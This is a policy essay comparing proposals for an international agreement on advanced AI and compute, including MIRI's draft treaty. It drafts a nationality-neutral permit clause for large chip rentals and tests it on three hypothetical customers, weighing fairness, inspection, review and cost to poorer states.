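The new American chip rule took effect on the day the two men met. Beijing had warned of countermeasures two days earlier but still held the meeting, so unequal controls have not stopped China from talking. So far, however, China has agreed only to measures that place little burden on it. An incident channel requires no inspectors or limits on development, and each side has the same duty to warn the other, so China can accept it without accepting a lower status.

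Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the American and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their emphasis on competing in AI "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Chip controls add another obstacle. If American inspectors asked to see a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing would have to consider that the visit might reveal which chips it held and how they got there. They would have much less to lose if buying the chips had been legal, or if the agreement barred inspectors from passing what they saw to export-control officials.

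## Writing an agreement that sorts by conduct

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest plan for putting foreign inspectors into both American and Chinese data centres, and it includes fifteen articles of treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Three other proposals give less procedural detail and treat states outside the agreement quite differently.

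### Four proposals

The MIRI draft sets the same limits for every member. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval. Members have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites that inspectors can watch.

Control over the rules is much less equal. The agreement is governed by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Any run that requires approval must get it in writing from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. A Kenyan university would therefore need two foreign governments to agree before it trained a medium-sized model, while Kenya would have no say over runs in Virginia.

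Members may normally sell AI chips to one another, but the technical body refuses sales to outsiders by default. Even members need the council's consensus to buy chipmaking equipment, because a state might join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders can rent chips in member states under supervision, though Scher and colleagues mention cutting off their access to rented chips and AI models as a further step. A later MIRI post adds bans on importing outsiders' AI services. Members would also forbid their own people to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world.

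Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty that gives more power to technical bodies. Public AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, audit models above it during development, and have the member state pause any that posed an unacceptable risk. States without an institute would have little influence over the threshold. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It makes no exception for an international laboratory, whereas several earlier proposals would let one train models forbidden to everyone else. It includes no penalty for nonmembers, but Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives to join.

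Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation instead certify states whose domestic rules for civilian AI meet common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares import limits of this kind with aviation, where states refuse flights from countries that lack certification from the UN's aviation agency. Certification would depend on a government's conduct but affect every company in the country, so a careful laboratory in an uncertified state would face the same trade restrictions as a careless one.

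*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an alliance founded by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and use their control over chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Any government could promise to regulate and share, but it is unclear whether the founders would accept that promise from a government that was not a democratic ally.

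| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who is exempt | What outsiders lose | How they can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, each with a veto | No state, though the technical body can authorise safe uses | Chips and chipmaking equipment | By accepting the obligations, though no article covers accession |
| Conditional treaty | Public AI safety institutes | Nobody | Nothing specified | Not specified |
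| Certification of states | An international AI organisation | Military AI | Trade in AI products with certified states | By passing certification |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies | Not specified | Chips and cloud computing | By making the same commitments, if the founders accept them |

### Who may join, and whom the limits bind

A short accession clause could let any state join once it has passed the required laws, declared its large data centres and admitted one inspection, and bar the founders from refusing a state that has done so. In the invented example of the middle power, such an offer was better than a fixed lower status because the state could earn full access. Definite requirements also let a finance ministry budget for joining.

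A government could meet the criteria, stock up on chips and then leave. The MIRI draft guards well against this by requiring a state to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal and, during that time, to give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. The same article would bind the United States, at least on paper. A drafter who used this rule would have less reason to screen applicants for loyalty, but governments with large data centres would hesitate longer before joining.

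One threshold is hard to apply equally when companies in the leading states already have models above it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their draft lets people keep using these models, since many have public weights, but bans further large-scale training on them. Most of the models without public weights belong to American and Chinese companies. A country whose companies had trained no models above the threshold could not catch up while the ban lasted, and the draft gives members no right to use models that others trained. The limit names no country, yet it would preserve a ranking much as the 1967 date in the nuclear treaty does. To offset this, a drafter could require the owners of the older closed models to sell access to customers in every member state on the same terms.

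Military programmes raise the same problem more sharply. If the agreement exempts them, a laboratory can move its largest training run under a defence contract, and the states with the biggest defence budgets gain most. If it covers them, the United States and China may refuse to sign. The MIRI draft applies one limit throughout but uses more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. A rival would probably accept no more than that. This arrangement favours states with many sensitive sites, so the agreement should also cap the share of a member's chips held at them.

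### Firms in states that stay out

The ozone treaty let a non-member trade if it could show that it complied with the controls. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to individual companies. A firm in a non-member state could rent chips located in a member state if it accepted the same checks as local firms and left a deposit there that it would forfeit for cheating.

The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule's scheme for cloud companies includes a condition that an agreement could reuse. The terms BIS published required companies with the widest approval to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. A drafter would copy this notice requirement and drop the limits that depended on where a company had its head office.

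This route weakens the pressure on governments to join, because a government whose best firms can get compute anyway loses little by refusing inspectors at home. Drafters have to decide how much unfairness to careful firms they will accept to gain more members. One compromise would let outside firms rent compute for a year at a time but reserve chip sales for member states.

Supervised access could also replace many refusals within the agreement. It leaves records, whereas a refusal sends the customer looking for another supplier or a smuggler. The methods in the MIRI draft include cameras, power readings, resident inspectors and rerunning a sample of a customer's declared jobs to check that the results match. Chips that reported their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that a competent state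 could not safely tamper with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a national regulator and a treaty's verification body need quite different things from such hardware. A treaty body has to allow for the possibility that the host government is helping to cheat.

Customers will also worry that the supervisor could shut off their chips. Under the MIRI draft, chips could have remote switches that let its council disable them when it cannot verify compliance. A hospital in Jakarta might reasonably prefer a slower chip that nobody in Washington or Beijing can turn off. The agreement would need to state when a shutdown is allowed and exempt services that lives depend on.

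### Reasons, review and exceptions

Every refusal should come with written reasons, which let an honest applicant fix the problem and make it harder for an official to invent a reason later. Where full reasons could expose an informant or an intercepted message, the government could give the applicant a summary and show the full file to reviewers with security clearance. Some applicants would learn only the general subject of the problem, such as ownership, but that is more than a Malaysian importer learns today.

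The review body needs to be independent of the strongest members. Under the MIRI draft, a state can raise a concern and must get an answer within five days. If the answer doesn't settle it, the complaint goes to the Executive Council, where every decision requires consensus, so the council could never find against the United States or China without that state's own vote. A panel of three people, none of them from the refusing state or the applicant's state, would be better. The refusal could stand while the panel reviewed it, so that appealing would not release the chips.

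Without a security exception, a frightened government will ignore the agreement or refuse to sign it. Under the draft, urgent changes to thresholds lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. A state that takes "protective actions", which range from sabotage to air strikes on a project aimed at superintelligence, must publish their purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. Drafters could apply both requirements to milder measures. For example, a member could suspend access for thirty days after notifying the others, if it named the harm and explained how the people it cut off were connected with that harm.

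The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models is a good test of this wording. It lasted 18 days, so a thirty-day limit would not have shortened it. The duty to explain would have mattered more, because the government would have had to show why a weakness in a model's safeguards justified cutting off a Canadian ministry while leaving an anonymous user in Ohio connected. Renewals are the exception's weak point, so the review body should have to approve any renewal after the first.

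The last of these choices is how to get legal cover under WTO rules, which founders should settle before the treaty takes effect. They can write a rule that admits compliant outsiders, which would give it a fair chance under the GATT's general exceptions. They can also apply for a waiver, which should be easier to get for an open rule. But an open rule gives founders less freedom, because a government that wanted to restrict a named rival would have to do so under its own law and defend it there.

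### Rewriting the 12,000,000 TPP threshold

The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre abroad supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in or owned from Macau or an embargoed state. To remove nationality from the rule, a drafter has to describe the harm without naming a country. Here the harm is that someone uses a large amount of computing power, without anyone checking, to build or run a model that can help kill many people or break into vital systems. A neutral version might read as follows.

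1. An operator may give a customer access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of advanced chips only if the customer holds a permit. The total includes chips at other operators' sites, and chips that companies under the same control, or working on the same project, are using. A company that uses its own chips is both operator and customer.
2. The authority of the member state where the chips are must grant a permit to any customer that
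   - names its owners and the people who will use the chips;
   - describes the work, which may not include weapons of mass destruction or unauthorised access to computers;
   - lets inspectors check how much computing power each job used, and whether the job trained a model or ran one;
   - has an accredited evaluator test any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and keeps the weights where they are if the test finds a listed dangerous ability.
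3. The authority decides within 30 days and gives written reasons for a refusal, which the customer may take to the review body.
4. This article applies in every member state and to customers of every nationality, including governments.

The sentence on companies that use their own chips is important and easy to leave out. Google and Microsoft own data centres, while start-ups and most foreign firms rent, so a rule that covered only rented compute would be neutral in its wording but would miss the biggest developers.

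The neutral clause also changes how customers are counted, by grouping each one with its affiliates. On Morrison Foerster's reading, the American rule adds together all customers from embargoed states, which makes sense only if they might all be acting for one adversary. Under the neutral clause, operators still have to look into ownership, but a hidden parent company no longer affects whether the rule applies, only whether two customers should be counted as one.

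### Three customers

Suppose a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore wants 2,000 H100s for 120 days to train a customer-service model. An American start-up makes the same request to the same data centre. A Brazilian university wants 800 H100s from an operator in Norway for six weeks to train a protein model for vaccine research. If the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, the two companies would each use about 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the university about 1.1 × 10²⁴. All three are above the threshold, so the clause would require an evaluation of each model.

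| Customer | American rule | Neutral clause | What is hardest to prove | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned firm in Singapore | Needs a licence, which officials judge case by case | Passes if it meets the four conditions | That it will do only the work it described | Its government orders it to hand over the model |
| American start-up | Passes with no check on the model | Passes if it meets the four conditions | That its security protects the weights | It releases a model whose dangerous abilities the test missed |
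| Brazilian university | Passes when it rents in Norway | Passes if it meets the four conditions | That every user is who they claim to be | Someone steals a researcher's login, or misuses the protein model |

The Chinese-owned firm gains most from the neutral clause. Under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, it would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy the chips, wherever it was based. For rented chips, the opening summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule provides for individual review but does not specify what would satisfy a reviewer. The clause sets requirements that the firm can meet by proving its ownership and opening its records. Because the firm cannot prove that it would refuse an order from Beijing, the clause limits what such an order could obtain. If the evaluation found that the model could help to make a pathogen, the weights would stay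 in the data centre. Otherwise, the firm could take the model home, and the Chinese army could use it for translation or logistics.

The start-up would no longer be free from checks. American companies would object that they had never needed a permit to train a model, and the clause would apply in Virginia as well as Singapore. Their objection would be reasonable if harm could come only from abroad, but an American start-up that published a model able to write working attack code would do as much damage as anyone else, and the present rule would not have required anyone to check the model.

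For the university, the clause adds paperwork to a rental that now needs no licence. Adopting the clause and leaving the rest of the November rule unchanged would also make little sense, since the university could then rent 800 chips in Norway but would still need a licence to have one delivered to São Paulo. The agreement would have to apply the same conditions to chips that customers buy.

The American threshold has the same weakness in all three cases because TPP measures how fast a customer can compute but not for how long. The university could stay below the threshold and do the same work by renting 700 chips for 48 days, and the two companies could do so by renting 750 chips for 320 days. A customer just under the threshold would exceed the limit in the MIRI draft's absolute ban in about 39 days. A second limit on total operations over a year would close most of this gap but require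 more record-keeping.

The threshold will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, about 84 H100s could do what 760 do now. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more universities and ordinary companies.

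### Would neutral rules arm a rival?

The Chinese-owned firm shows why McBride and Thierer fear that a treaty would help America's rivals. Because the firm obeys every rule, it gets its compute, and no inspection can prevent it from strengthening a Chinese economy and army that the United States may one day face.

The objection is strongest against an agreement that only opens access. It is weaker against one that also caps what everybody may build. Under the MIRI draft, for example, neither rival would be allowed to use the extra chips to train a more powerful model. The concern then is cheating, and how serious that is depends on the quality of inspection, which McBride and Thierer expect to be poor. They also say that people disagree, even within one country, about what it means for AI to be "aligned" or "safe". That is a good reason to base the treaty's conditions on things inspectors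 can count or test, such as chips, training operations and the ability to break into a network, rather than on a model's values.

Some aims cannot be written as neutral rules. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States help to build secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards so that the two countries "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". A Saudi data centre could meet every security standard and still be big enough to threaten that lead. A founder that insists on keeping its lead can write the agreement explicitly as an alliance, but should expect China to stay out. If the founders want China to join, they have to accept that Chinese firms which pass the checks will get the compute.

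A partial compromise would set common rules for testing, training limits and inspection but leave chip exports to national law, so each government could keep its present controls. The agreement would then offer outsiders very little, and Chinese officials would still worry that inspectors were working for the export-control agency. A schedule that relaxed the export controls as inspections succeeded would give both sides a reason to continue, but the agreement would have to cover the controls from the start.

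### Who writes the criteria

Shivam Kumar, whose post on Völkerrechtsblog criticised the American tiers, is just as sceptical of the usual remedy. He wants any system to publish its basis, give affected states a say and include some form of review. But he points out that such a system still sorts countries, and that states with more technology will have more influence over which criteria count as principled. He notes that the 1986 UN Declaration on the Right to Development was also a statement of principle, and it has not prevented arrangements that cancel the right in practice.

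He is right, and the clause above illustrates it. The 12,000,000 figure came from an American agency, the 10²⁴ line came from researchers in California, and the evaluators who would test the university's protein model work mostly in rich countries. None of that makes the conditions wrong, but a Brazilian negotiator would have good reason to ask who chose them.

Kumar answers that shared control is better than none, citing the replacement of CoCom by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has more members and publishes its lists. The example is mixed, because the wider membership let Russia block additions to the lists and the United States went back to acting alone. An AI agreement could avoid both extremes by letting members change technical thresholds by a large majority, say three-quarters, that must include states from several regions. The leading states would dislike losing their veto over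 thresholds, but they might accept this if they kept a veto over amendments to the treaty.

Unequal influence would also show up in permit decisions. Authorities could publish how many permits they granted and refused, and how long each decision took, by the applicant's home state. Suppose that after two years they had refused 1% of applicants from the founding states and 15% of the others. Weaker security among the others might explain some of the difference. The review body could compare cases with similar records and see how much of the difference remained.

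The cost of a permit can exclude applicants even if none are refused. Suppose that a security audit, legal advice and staff time for one permit cost $200,000, and that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. The university's six weeks of chip rental would cost about $2 million, so the permit would add 10%. A frontier laboratory using 100,000 chips for a year would spend about $2.2 billion, so the permit would add less than 0.01%. The same conditions might therefore lead the university, but not the laboratory, to give up.

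It would help to set fees in proportion to computing power and to make the operator responsible for the security audit, since the operator can spread the expense over many customers. MIRI suggests that richer members share the costs of poorer ones, mainly to bring small countries in. Evaluation capacity is harder to supply with money alone. If only a few evaluators can test a protein model for dangerous abilities, a university will wait in the same queue as the largest laboratories, which will have staff to deal with it. The agreement could reserve some of the evaluators' time for small applicants. It could also treat a permit as granted if the authority missed its 30-day deadline, although that would let some risky projects through whenever the authority was short of staff.
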